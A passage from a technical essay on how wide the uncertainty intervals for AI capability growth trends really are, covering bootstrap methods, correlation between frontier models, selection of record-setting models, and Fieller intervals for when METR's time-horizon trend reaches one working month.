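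The bootstrap-t interval works differently. For each artificial data set it records the slope $b^*$ and also that data set's own standard error, and forms

$$t^* = \frac{b^* - \hat b}{\mathrm{SE}^*} .$$

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios, $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$, take the place of the values in a printed t table. The interval is

$$\big(\hat b - q_{0.975}\,\mathrm{SE},\;\; \hat b - q_{0.025}\,\mathrm{SE}\big).$$

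The upper percentile of the ratio sets the lower end of the interval, and vice versa. The method assumes only that the ratio has much the same distribution in the artificial data as in reality. This is weaker than assuming the same of the slope itself. Because the method recomputes the standard error for each artificial dataset, the interval also reflects how poorly seven points determine their own scatter. Unlike the percentile interval, it depends on the scale, so for trends like METR's the natural choice is to compute it for the slope and then take reciprocals of its endpoints.

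### Why the percentile interval is too narrow

Two errors shrink the percentile interval, and for residual resampling both have simple formulas.

The residuals are smaller than the true deviations because least squares fits the line to make them small. The usual estimate of scatter compensates by dividing the sum of squares by $n-2$. Resampling doesn't make this correction, because it treats the seven residuals as a complete population, whose variance is the sum of squares divided by $n$. The bootstrap therefore uses a scatter of $\sqrt{1.788/7} = 0.505$ doublings for the seven-model series, instead of 0.598. The standard error of the slope shrinks by the same factor, $\sqrt{5/7} = 0.845$, from 0.00067 to 0.00057.

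The percentiles then make it worse. The slope is a weighted sum of residuals, so its bootstrap distribution is close to normal, and the middle 95% extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, against 2.57 for the t interval. Together the two errors give a width of

$$\frac{1.96}{2.57}\times\sqrt{\frac{5}{7}} \approx 0.64$$

of the t interval's. The slope runs from about 0.00613 to 0.00836 doublings a day, which is a doubling time of 120 to 163 days against 111 to 181.

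The coverage follows from the same numbers. The percentile interval contains the true slope $b$ whenever the estimate lies within $1.96\sqrt{(n-2)/n}$ ordinary standard errors of it. If the errors are independent and normal with equal spread, that distance has a t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom, so

$$\text{coverage} \approx P\!\left(|t_{n-2}| \le 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{n-2}{n}}\right).$$

With seven models the limit is 1.66 standard errors, and a t variable with 5 degrees of freedom falls within it 84% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of models. Its figures are approximate because the calculation assumes the bootstrap distribution is exactly normal.

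| Number of models | Width relative to the t interval | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Widening needed to match the t interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 77% | × 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 84% | × 1.55 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 90% | × 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 92% | × 1.13 |

With seven models, the 95% interval misses about one time in six instead of one in twenty. The problem is mostly gone by 20 models, but trends fitted only to recent releases usually have fewer. For the five 2025 models alone, the percentile interval is roughly 94 to 159 days, while the t interval is 76 to 257, so the bootstrap leaves out most of the slower growth rates that the t interval includes. More resamples don't help, because neither error comes from having too few.

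### Coverage in simulations

A simulation can check an interval directly. The experimenter picks the true value, generates thousands of data sets and counts how many of the resulting intervals contain that value.

Hesterberg simulated bootstrap intervals for the mean of a sample, using 10,000 samples in most settings and 10,000 resamples of each. The shrinkage is a little milder for a mean than for a line, because a mean uses one degree of freedom and a line uses two. He calculated that a nominal 95% percentile interval misses 7.7% of the time on each side with 5 observations, 4.8% with 10 and 3.6% with 20, against a target of 2.5%. This calculation leaves out some further random error in the percentiles. In his simulations with normal data, the bootstrap-t did very well even in the smallest samples.

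Coverage was much worse with skewed data. When Hesterberg drew from an exponential distribution, every method's interval missed the true value too often on the side of the long tail. Getting the error rate on each side within a tenth of its target took about 100 observations with the bootstrap-t, 2,400 with the percentile interval and nearly 5,000 with the ordinary t interval. The t interval still beat the percentile interval up to 34 observations, because in that range the percentile interval's narrowness reduces accuracy more than skewness does. Seven residuals are too few to judge skewness, but if new models tend to sit slightly below the trend and occasionally land far above it, even the better intervals here have less than their stated coverage.

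Freedman and Peters (1984), in *Bootstrapping a Regression Equation*, studied a regression that the US Department of Energy used to predict industrial energy demand from 18 years of data on 10 regions. The equation had 15 coefficients, and the fit also had to estimate how the regions' errors moved together. Freedman and Peters resampled whole years of residuals to keep the regions' errors from the same year together. To compare the bootstrap's answer with a known one, they then treated the fitted equation as the truth, generated artificial histories from it and bootstrapped each history.

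The estimated effect of fuel price had an actual standard deviation of 0.028, while the conventional formula typically gave 0.011 and the bootstrap 0.022. Across all the coefficients, the conventional standard errors were too small by factors of 1.5 to 3, and the bootstrap ones were still too small by 20% to 30%. A straight line through seven horizons has a formula that is exact under its assumptions, which Freedman and Peters's equation lacked, and there the formula does better than the bootstrap.

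*Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2007) is the closest match in sample size. Economists often have thousands of observations in only a few independent groups, such as states, and the number of groups then limits precision. Each group corresponds to an AI model here. Cameron and colleagues simulated between 5 and 30 groups of 30 observations, with 1,000 data sets for each setting, and tested the true slope at the 5% level. The test rejects the true slope exactly when the corresponding 95% interval misses it, so the rejection rates below should all be 5%.

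| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula for grouped data, normal quantiles | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Pairs bootstrap standard error, normal quantiles | 15.2% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| BCa, pairs | 16.1% | 10.6% | 8.7% |
| Bootstrap-t, pairs | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Bootstrap-t, residuals | 3.4% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Bootstrap-t, wild | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |

The simulation error is about one percentage point, so small differences can't be distinguished from noise. The large differences match the derivation above. Intervals based on normal quantiles or percentiles miss the true value far too often with 5 or 10 groups, and BCa barely helps, although it is more refined in theory. The bootstrap-t improves coverage, most of all when it keeps the predictor values fixed.

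When Cameron and colleagues made the scatter depend on the predictor, wild bootstrap-t intervals still missed the true value only 5.3% of the time with five groups. Intervals that used residual resampling only to get a standard error had worked well in the first simulation, but now missed it 18.1% of the time. AI trends may also have unequal scatter, since the two GPT-4 models account for 80% of the squared errors in the seven-model series.

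Pairs resampling can also make intervals uselessly wide. In simulations based on US wage data, with a policy that only some states adopt, the pairs bootstrap-t rejected the true value just 0.6% of the time with six states. Some resamples contained only one state with the policy, or only one without it. The regression then fitted that state perfectly, so the standard error was close to zero and $t^*$ was very large.

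The same thing happens to trend lines when a resample contains only two distinct models, because a line through two points has no residuals. This occurs in 0.3% of resamples with seven models, which is tolerable, but in 9.6% with five. For the five 2025 models, infinite values of $t^*$ make up more than 2.5% of the distribution at each end, so a 95% pairs bootstrap-t interval has no finite limits.

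Different bootstraps can give quite different p-values on the same data. Cameron and colleagues reanalysed a study of a tax reform's effect on health insurance, treating its eight years as eight groups. They tested whether the effect differed from a chosen value and obtained a p-value of 0.043 using normal quantiles, 0.070 with the wild bootstrap-t, 0.112 with the residual bootstrap-t and 0.209 with the pairs bootstrap-t. They considered the pairs result implausibly large. An analyst who chose the method after seeing these results could have reported a difference that was significant at the 5% level, only at the 10% level, or at neither.

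### Remedies and what they cost in width

The simplest fix is to multiply each residual by $\sqrt{n/(n-2)}$ before resampling, which restores the scatter that the fitting removed. For the seven-model series this gives an interval of 117 to 169 days, the same as using 1.96 standard errors on each side, and raises the approximate coverage from 84% to 89%. Freedman and Peters warn that this factor applies only to a standard regression with equal scatter. In their energy model they had to estimate the shortfall with a second bootstrap, which brought the remaining error in the standard errors below 10%.

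Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval repairs both errors by reading more extreme percentiles. His formula is for a mean. Adapted to a line, the lower percentile becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{n-2}}\;t_{0.975,\,n-2}\right),$$

where $t_{0.975,\,n-2}$ is the multiplier from the t interval. For seven models this is 0.12%, so only about 12 of 10,000 resamples lie beyond each end. If the bootstrap distribution is normal, the result is the t interval again, 111 to 181 days. The bootstrap-t based on residuals comes out close to the same place when the errors are normal. Neither is worth much extra trouble in that case, since a pocket calculator and a t table will do.

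The jackknife is a more cautious remedy for unequal scatter. It leaves out one model at a time and builds a standard error from how far the slope moves:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{jack}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat b_{(i)} - \hat b\big)^2} ,$$

where $\hat b_{(i)}$ is the slope without model $i$. In the simulation by Cameron and colleagues, standard errors of this kind cut the miss rate with five groups from 19.5% to 8.8%. With 10 groups and t quantiles the miss rate was 5.4%, close to ideal. For the seven-model series the jackknife standard error is 0.00162, about 2.4 times the usual one.

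| Method, seven-model series | Doubling time (days) | Width in slope relative to the t interval |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals, percentile | 120–163 | 0.64 |
| Wild, percentile | 118–166 | 0.71 |
| Enlarged residuals, percentile | 117–169 | 0.76 |
| Pairs, percentile (rough) | 105–160 | 0.9 |
| t interval, or expanded percentile | 111–181 | 1 |
| Jackknife standard error, t quantiles | 88–325 | 2.4 |

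The wild bootstrap gives a narrow interval here because it uses percentiles. The version that did well in simulation combines random signs with the bootstrap-t and imposes the growth rate under test. Its interval contains every candidate growth rate that the test does not reject. To test a rate, one refits the line with that slope fixed and flips the signs of the residuals. Seven models allow only $2^7 = 128$ sign patterns, or about three in each 2.5% tail, and five models allow 32, or less than one in each tail.

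The jackknife interval, 88 to 325 days, is so wide because removing GPT-4 0314 changes the slope so much. If the scatter is equal at every date, the t interval already accounts for that model's leverage and the jackknife interval is too wide. If the old models' horizons are much noisier than the recent ones, the t interval is too narrow. METR's large revisions to both GPT-4 estimates give some support to the second possibility. For a series this short, the t interval is a reasonable default, and the jackknife is worth computing as well to show how much the result depends on one point.

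### When one old model decides the interval

A forecaster with few recent models can add older ones, but the resulting interval often looks more reliable than it is. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, is the extreme case. Kwa and colleagues put its horizon at 2 seconds, which is close to the shortest their suite can measure because its shortest tasks take a person about one second.

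Adding GPT-2 to the seven-model series lengthens the doubling time from 138 days to 187 and moves the t interval from 111–181 days to 156–232. The new interval is about 40% narrower when expressed as a slope, but it excludes the 138-day estimate from the other seven models. GPT-2 has a leverage of 0.85, so the fitted line has to pass close to it. If GPT-2's horizon were half a second instead of two, the doubling time would be 163 days, and if it were three seconds, 195 days. METR's own long trend hardly changes, because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also constrain its early end.

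Resampling does not determine whether GPT-2 belongs in the fit. Residual resampling includes it every time and assumes that its deviation from the trend is like any other model's. Pairs resampling omits it from $(7/8)^8$, or 34%, of resamples. Those resamples centre near the seven-model answer and the rest near the eight-model answer, so the interval mixes two trends in proportions that depend only on the number of models.

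METR's January announcement shows the same contrast. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. When it combined these models' old estimates with the new ones, the doubling time was 196.5 days, compared with 131 days for the new estimates since 2023. METR noted that the combined series looked slightly less linear than the old one. The upper end of the post-2023 interval is 161 days, well below 196.5. Bootstrapping either series would not remove this gap, because each bootstrap is run with the period of constant growth already fixed.

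## How many independent observations a series of frontier models contains

The t interval of 111 to 181 days for the seven-model series assumes that the models' departures from the trend are independent, as do most bootstraps over models. But OpenAI made four of the seven models and Anthropic made the other three, and a company usually builds a new model with much of the data, code and know-how it used for its last one. If the departures are related, the seven models provide less information than seven independent observations would, and the interval is too narrow.

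### What models have in common

Different models make the same mistakes, which is one sign of common origins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option an average of 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%.

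On Hugging Face, two models agreed 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared company added only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. Frontier models are the most accurate ones, so fitting a trend line to models from several developers doesn't guarantee that the observations are largely independent.

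Company names are also an unreliable guide to whether models share an origin. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that errors in foundation models can carry over to the models fine-tuned from them.

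These figures describe models' answers to single questions, and some of the agreement may come from badly written questions. The uncertainty in a trend line depends instead on the correlation between whole models' distances from the line. That correlation could be high or low whatever the agreement on individual answers, and it also depends on the errors from shared tasks that METR's bootstrap is meant to capture.

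Shared methods are a more direct reason to expect correlated distances from the trend line. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had released their own. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from the research institute Epoch AI, found a one-off jump in performance with reasoning models and a trend two to three times as fast afterwards. A new method that lifts one model above the old line tends to lift later models too, including those from competitors.

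### Eighteen records, thirteen from OpenAI

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. In the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, 18 models from GPT-4 onwards beat every earlier model, counting at most one per day. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic 3 and Google DeepMind 2, so the trend through these points largely reflects OpenAI's releases.

The count depends on how one treats models released together. On five of those days, OpenAI released a second model that also beat the old record. For example, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March 2026 with scores of 156.5 and 158.6, against a previous best of 156.2. Including all five second models would raise the number of points from 18 to 23 but add almost no information about the growth rate, because each shares its release date and much of its development with a model already on the list.

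Four of the 18 models beat the previous record by less than one point, although the 90% interval around a single score is typically about five points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase in the point estimate as a new record and acknowledges that some of the differences are within the intervals. Re-estimating the index can also change which models set records. Claude Fable 5 holds the record in the September data, but in an earlier edition it scored 161.0, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3.

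### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. It has simple formulas for a mean. The mean of $n$ independent observations with variance $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Suppose instead that neighbouring observations in a series have correlation $r$, those two places apart $r^2$, and so on. For a long series the variance of the mean is then larger by a factor of $(1+r)/(1-r)$, so

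$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

Twelve models at $r = 0.5$ count as about 4 independent observations. The formula behind this estimate is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate as the series gets longer. An exact calculation for 12 models gives 4.5.

The other formula is for groups, such as models from the same developer. If every group has $m$ members, any two members of a group have correlation $r$, and different groups are independent, then for a mean

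$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

exactly. At $r = 0$ every model counts in full, and at $r = 1$ only the number of groups counts. When groups differ in size, $m$ becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by $n$. That is 3.6 for the seven-model series and 10.1 for Epoch's 18 records. At $r = 0.5$ both series have an effective size of about 3, even though one has more than twice as many models, because so many of Epoch's records come from a single company.

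For a slope, both formulas are only rough guides, because the effect of a shared error depends on when the affected models were released. Suppose METR's agent software suited Anthropic's models and doubled all three of their horizons. Correcting this would lengthen the doubling time of the seven-model series from 138 days to 155, because all the Anthropic models came out in 2025 and their inflated horizons make the line steeper. If both companies' releases had been spread over the same dates, the same error would have raised the line without changing its slope. Fitting one growth rate while allowing each developer its own level removes this kind of error and gives a doubling time of 133 days.

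Errors that fade slowly can distort an estimated slope more than an estimated mean. A run of positive errors in the last year of a short series looks just like faster growth.

### Why the data can't supply the correlation

A dozen points are far too few to estimate $r$ reliably by correlating each residual with the next. Epoch fits a line through 13 record-setting reasoning models, and the correlation between neighbouring residuals from that line is 0.02. The standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{13}$, or 0.28, so a 95% range runs from about −0.5 to 0.6. The 13 models could be nearly independent, as the estimate suggests, but if $r$ is 0.6 they count as fewer than 4 independent observations.

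The estimated correlation also tends to be too low, because a fitted line absorbs part of any slow drift in the errors. For a straight line fitted to $n$ points, the shortfall is roughly $(2+4r)/n$, where $r$ is the true correlation. With 13 points and a true correlation of 0.5, the average estimate would be about 0.2.

In the seven-model series, the estimated correlation is −0.33. With that value, the serial formula would count the seven models as 14 independent observations, which is not credible. Independent errors would give about −0.27 on average with these release dates, because the residuals must balance around the fitted line. The estimate is therefore consistent with independence but rules out little else.

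A single large residual can hide persistent errors. If one line is fitted through all 18 of Epoch's records, the four models after GPT-4 all fall about 4 points below it. But GPT-4 is 9 points above the line, and the change of sign between it and the next model cancels most of the evidence of persistence, leaving an estimated correlation of 0.12.

Resampling whole developers instead of models would in principle account for the dependence among each company's models. With two developers, there are only three possible results. A quarter of the draws contain OpenAI twice and give a doubling time of 135 days, a quarter contain Anthropic twice and give 113 days, and half contain both and give the original estimate of 138 days. The percentile interval is therefore 113 to 138 days. It is narrower than the interval that ignores dependence, and its upper end equals the original estimate. Cameron and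 colleagues saw intervals fail even with five groups.

### A random walk with drift

Since the data can't determine the correlation, it helps to see what happens at the opposite extreme from independence. In a random walk with drift, a departure from the trend never fades. If a model comes out one doubling ahead of schedule, the expected path of every later model moves up by one doubling as well. For the log horizons $y_i$, with $\Delta_i$ days between one model and the next,

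$$y_i = y_{i-1} + b\,\Delta_i + u_i , \qquad \operatorname{Var}(u_i) = \sigma^2 \Delta_i .$$

The drift $b$ is the growth rate, and the surprise $u_i$ is typically larger over a longer gap. The best estimate of the drift uses only the first and last models. They are 6.51 doublings apart over 986 days, so

$$\hat b = \frac{6.51}{986} = 0.00661 \text{ doublings per day},$$

which gives a doubling time of 151 days. The models in between affect only the estimate of how large the surprises are.

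| Step to | Days | Change in log₂ horizon | Expected from drift | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 237 | +0.04 | +1.57 | −1.53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 476 | +4.06 | +3.14 | +0.91 |
| o3 | 51 | +1.01 | +0.34 | +0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | −0.26 | +0.24 | −0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | +1.08 | +0.51 | +0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | +0.58 | +0.72 | −0.14 |

Square each surprise, divide by the number of days in the step, and add up the six results. The total is 0.0319. Dividing by 5 (six steps, less one for the drift) gives $\hat\sigma^2 = 0.00637$ per day, and the standard error of the drift is

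$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat b) = \sqrt{\frac{0.00637}{986}} = 0.00254 .$$

This is 3.8 times the standard error under independent errors. With the same t multiplier of 2.57, the interval for the growth rate runs from 0.00007 to 0.0131 doublings a day, which puts the doubling time between 76 days and about 14,000 days (almost 40 years). The upper end is meaningless as a forecast, and slightly larger surprises would have left the interval with no upper end.

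This standard error depends on the length of the series in days, not on the number of models. Testing ten more models from the same period would give a better estimate of $\sigma$ and a somewhat smaller t multiplier, but would not change the underlying uncertainty about the drift. Halving the standard error would take a series four times as long, nearly 11 years.

The main objection to a random walk is that it treats measurement noise as permanent. Claude Opus 4 came out with a shorter horizon than o3, and the fit treats this as a setback from which all later models had to recover. But o3 still existed, so the frontier had not moved back. METR's published intervals, with the correlation of 0.38 between models' task errors, imply a standard error of about 0.43 doublings in the gap between these two horizons, so the surprise of −0.50 could be almost entirely noise. If Claude Opus 4's measured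 horizon was too low by chance, that error would not carry over to GPT-5.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the step between the two GPT-4 models. The surprise of −1.53 is about 2.5 times the standard error of that gap, so some of the shortfall probably reflects a real lull in progress. Assuming independent errors is a mistake in the opposite direction here, because it treats a lull or a breakthrough as unrelated to the results of later models.

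Probably only part of a model's error persists in later models. In an illustrative middle case, the correlation between two models' departures from the trend halves with every 180 days between their releases. The 180-day figure is an assumption, because seven data points are too few to estimate it.

| Assumption about departures from trend | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) | Standard error of slope, relative |
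|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 138 | 111–181 | 1 |
| Correlation halves every 180 days | 145 | 96–296 | 2.0 |
| Permanent (random walk) | 151 | 76–14,000 | 3.8 |

The estimate changes by less than 10% from the top row to the bottom, while the interval widens from fairly informative to useless. Most plausible cases lie between independence and the random walk, provided that growth has a constant underlying rate. The middle row suggests that even moderate persistence is enough to double the uncertainty about the growth rate.

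### Keeping only the record-setters

Forecasters rarely fit a trend to every model. According to Epoch AI, earlier work by both Epoch and METR kept by default only models that beat all previous releases. METR also chose not to test some models on its new task suite because they had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. Of the 14 it kept, 11 had been the best when they were released.

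Keeping only the models that set records pushes the trend line up. A measured score is true capability plus error, and a model with a positive error is more likely to set a record. Suppose five models have the same true horizon, and their measured log horizons have independent errors with a standard deviation of half a doubling, roughly what METR's intervals imply. The highest of the five measurements will on average be 0.58 doublings too high, which makes that model's horizon look 1.5 times as long as it is. The actual bias should be smaller, because some of METR's error is common to all models and doesn't affect which one sets a record.

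A constant bias would not affect the growth rate, but this bias can change over time in at least two ways. The first model in a series doesn't have to beat an earlier one, so it lacks the upward bias of later models. The number of contenders may also grow. In the example, the expected bias is 0.28 doublings with two contenders and 0.77 with ten. A rise from two to ten during the seven-model series would add about 0.49 doublings of false progress, or 7% of the 6.5 doublings between its first and last models. A fall in the number of contenders would have the opposite effect.

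Record scores rise even when there is no underlying trend. If $n$ equally capable models, whose scores differ only by chance, come out in random order, the expected number of records is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$, and a line through them always slopes upwards. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after GPT-4 in an edition of the index that covered 168 models, for which this formula gives about 6 records. The progress is therefore real, but an upward line through record-setters is weaker evidence of steady growth than it looks. Excluding models that didn't set a record also removes many of the points below the line, which can make the scatter and the interval too small.

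Fitting only the record-setting models makes little difference in the seven-model series. Claude Opus 4 is the only model that didn't set a record, and leaving it out changes the doubling time from 138 days to 137. GPT-4 1106 beats its predecessor by only a tenth of a minute, so whether it counts as a record is largely a matter of chance. Without it the doubling time would be 153 days.

It is safer to choose models without looking at their scores. For its report on acceleration, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with mainline numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. It also tried using the best score available on each day, either held flat between records or interpolated. It included interpolation because more frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster. Its broad conclusions held up under all these choices.

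The daily versions turn at most a few dozen records into hundreds of points without adding independent information. When Epoch tested how stable its ranking of curves was, it removed blocks of neighbouring days, each a tenth of the data, because deleting a single day would have changed almost nothing.

### Forty-seven models and an interval of 5.1 to 5.5 months

Researchers often publish trends without accounting for dependence between models. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) fitted a line to the logarithm of training compute for 47 frontier models from September 2010 to August 2024. They reported a doubling time of 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5. They took this interval directly from an ordinary least squares regression, which amounts to treating the 47 models as independent.

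A rough correction is to widen the interval in the growth rate by $\sqrt{(1+r)/(1-r)}$, although this factor is derived for a mean, not a growth rate. At $r = 0.5$, the 47 models count as about 16, and the interval for the doubling time becomes 5.0 to 5.7 months. At $r = 0.8$, they count as about 5, and the interval becomes 4.8 to 6.0 months. That is three times as wide as the uncorrected interval, but the doubling time would still be known to within about 13%. Dependence matters less here than in the seven-model series because these data cover nearly 14 years and about 31 doublings, compared with less than three years and 6.5 doublings.

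O'Neill and colleagues ran 298 fits, kept the 158 with an $R^2$ of at least 0.5 and an interval narrower than twice the doubling time, and presented 12 of them. This selection makes the trends look more regular than AI trends in general, which adds a little to the impression of precision, although the compute trend would easily have passed any reasonable filter.

The same paper extrapolates capability to 2030 from a much narrower set of models. O'Neill and colleagues kept only the models in METR's data with "gpt" in their names, which left 10 of 32. All ten come from OpenAI, and five are GPT-4, its later versions or GPT-4o. The fitted doubling time is about 7 months, from which the paper projects models roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030.

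## METR's date for one-month tasks: intervals for when a trend crosses a threshold

O'Neill and colleagues used their fitted line to predict capability in 2030. Forecasters more often choose a capability and estimate when models will reach it, which statisticians call inverse prediction. The formula for that date divides by the growth rate, so when the growth rate is uncertain, the interval for the date can extend very far into the future or have no upper limit.

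### METR's extrapolation to 167 working hours

Kwa and colleagues estimated when frontier models would reach a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees tend to finish onboarding and start producing economic value at around that point. Their central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. A rough calculation from OpenAI's o3 gives a similar date. When o3 was released in April 2025, its horizon was 110 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings short of 167 hours. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would reach 167 hours in December 2028. The trend line reaches 167 hours some months later because o3 was above the line.

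The current version of the paper gives this interval as mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion. Only the second range is two years wide and centred on mid-2029, so 2031 is probably a slip.

The interval comes from a sensitivity analysis in which Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data 10,000 times in each of several ways, refitted the trend and recorded when it reached 167 hours. Three of the perturbations resample the tasks, the runs and the list of models, which METR's doubling-time bootstrap does not resample. A fourth varies the analysis itself, using ten combinations of settings for the task-family weights and the regularization. The fifth multiplies every task's human time by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of human times.

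This last perturbation shows how much extra noise would scatter the date, but it can't remove the bias that existing noise has caused. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Because of these errors, the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose listed times are too long, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Few measurements exist to correct this, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

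One correction METR tried suggests that frontier horizons should be about 30% shorter, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Shortening the five 2025 horizons in the seven-model series by 30% moves the date when the line reaches 167 hours from late October 2027 to early April 2028.

Kwa and colleagues also fitted a trend to 2024 and 2025 alone, when progress was faster. This fit puts about half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, roughly two years before the main estimate. They have little confidence in it because it uses only seven frontier models, but the choice of period moves the date by about the full width of the 80% interval. They also warn that the analysis leaves out future changes in the trend and whether benchmark results carry over to real work, and they attribute most of their uncertainty to these two omissions.

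### The delta method

For a straight-line fit, the crossing date has a formula, and so does its interval. Write $\bar x$ for the average release day and $\bar y$ for the average log horizon. The line passes through that point, so it reaches threshold $T$ on day

$$x_0 = \bar x + \frac{\log_2 T - \bar y}{b} .$$

In the seven-model series, the average date is day 625.3 and the average base-2 logarithm of the time horizon in minutes is 5.600. The threshold of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, whose base-2 logarithm is 13.29, so the line has to rise 7.69 doublings from the average point. At 0.00725 doublings a day, this takes 1,061 days, so the line crosses the threshold on day 1,687, in late October 2027.

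Two errors affect this date. If $\bar y$ is off by a small amount $\delta$, the date moves by $\delta/b$. If the slope is off by $\epsilon$, the date moves by about $(x_0-\bar x)\,\epsilon/b$, which grows with the distance to the milestone. The two errors are independent in a least-squares fit with independent, equally spread deviations, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x_0) \approx \frac{s}{b}\sqrt{\frac1n + \frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j d_j^2}} .$$

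Here $s$ is the residual standard deviation, 0.598 doublings, and $d_j$ is model $j$'s distance in days from the average release date. This is the delta method, which treats the date as a linear function of the two errors. *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, by Parker, Vining and colleagues, derives the same expression with one more term for the scatter of a single new observation.

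For the seven models, $s/b$ is 82.5 days and the square root is $\sqrt{0.143+1.421} = 1.25$, so the standard error is 103 days. Multiplying by 2.57 gives 265 days on each side, so the 95% interval runs from early February 2027 to mid-July 2028. Uncertainty in the slope accounts for 91% of the variance.

Kwa and colleagues make the same point with o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, the horizon would reach one month 4.8 years after o1's release. A true horizon half as long would delay that date by 0.6 years, but a true doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. An interval for a distant milestone therefore depends mostly on how well the forecaster knows the growth rate.

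### Fieller's interval and its later tail

The delta method always gives a symmetric interval, although the date isn't a linear function of the slope. Fieller's method, which the statistician E. C. Fieller developed in papers from 1932 onwards, avoids the approximation by testing candidate dates one at a time. Take a candidate $u$ days after the average release date. If the true line really crosses the threshold then, $\log_2 T - \bar y - b\,u$ differs from zero only by sampling error, and dividing it by its standard error gives a quantity with Student's t distribution. The interval keeps every candidate for which

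$$\frac{\left|\log_2 T - \bar y - b\,u\right|}{s\sqrt{\dfrac1n + \dfrac{u^2}{\sum_j d_j^2}}} \;\le\; t ,$$

where $t$ is the usual multiplier, 2.57 for seven models at 95%. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $u$. With $\hat u$ for the estimated distance of 1,061 days, its solutions are

$$u = \frac{1}{1-g}\left[\hat u \pm \frac{t\,s}{b}\sqrt{\frac{1-g}{n}+\frac{\hat u^2}{\sum_j d_j^2}}\,\right], \qquad g = \left(\frac{t\,\mathrm{SE}(b)}{b}\right)^2 .$$

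Setting $g$ to zero gives the delta method, so the delta method is more reliable the closer $g$ is to zero. For the seven models, $g$ is 0.057. The solutions are 845 and 1,406 days, which give an interval from late March 2027 to early October 2028.

On a chart, this interval is the range of dates at which the confidence band around the trend line contains 167 hours. A horizontal line at 167 hours enters the band through its upper edge in March 2027 and leaves through its lower edge in October 2028. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, prove geometrically that Fieller's sets for the ratio of two normal means have exactly their stated coverage. The coverage is also exact for a trend line, under the same conditions that make the t interval on the slope exact.

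Fieller's interval extends 217 days before the central estimate and 344 days after it. It is asymmetric for the same reason as the interval for the doubling time. The 7.69 doublings take 857 days at the fast end of the slope's confidence interval, 204 fewer than estimated, and 1,393 days at the slow end, 332 more than estimated. The delta method gives a symmetric interval, which starts seven weeks too early and ends eleven weeks too early.

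The interval also widens as the threshold moves away from the data. The table shows Fieller's 95% limits for several thresholds, using the same line fitted to seven models.

| Threshold | Line crosses | Early end (days before) | Late end (days after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 minutes (centre of the data) | Nov 2024 | 83 | 83 |
| 8 hours | Feb 2026 | 114 | 169 |
| 40 hours | Jan 2027 | 166 | 260 |
| 167 hours | Oct 2027 | 217 | 344 |
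| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | Mar 2029 | 308 | 495 |

For very distant thresholds, only the slope matters, and the wait from November 2024 could be about 19% shorter or 31% longer than estimated, the same proportions as in the interval for the doubling time.

None of this accounts for the choice of data. At the 80% level that METR uses, Fieller's interval for the seven models is June 2027 to April 2028. It ends before METR's interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 begins. The two fits use different models and different versions of the task suite, and their doubling times are 138 and 207 days respectively.

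### When the interval has no end

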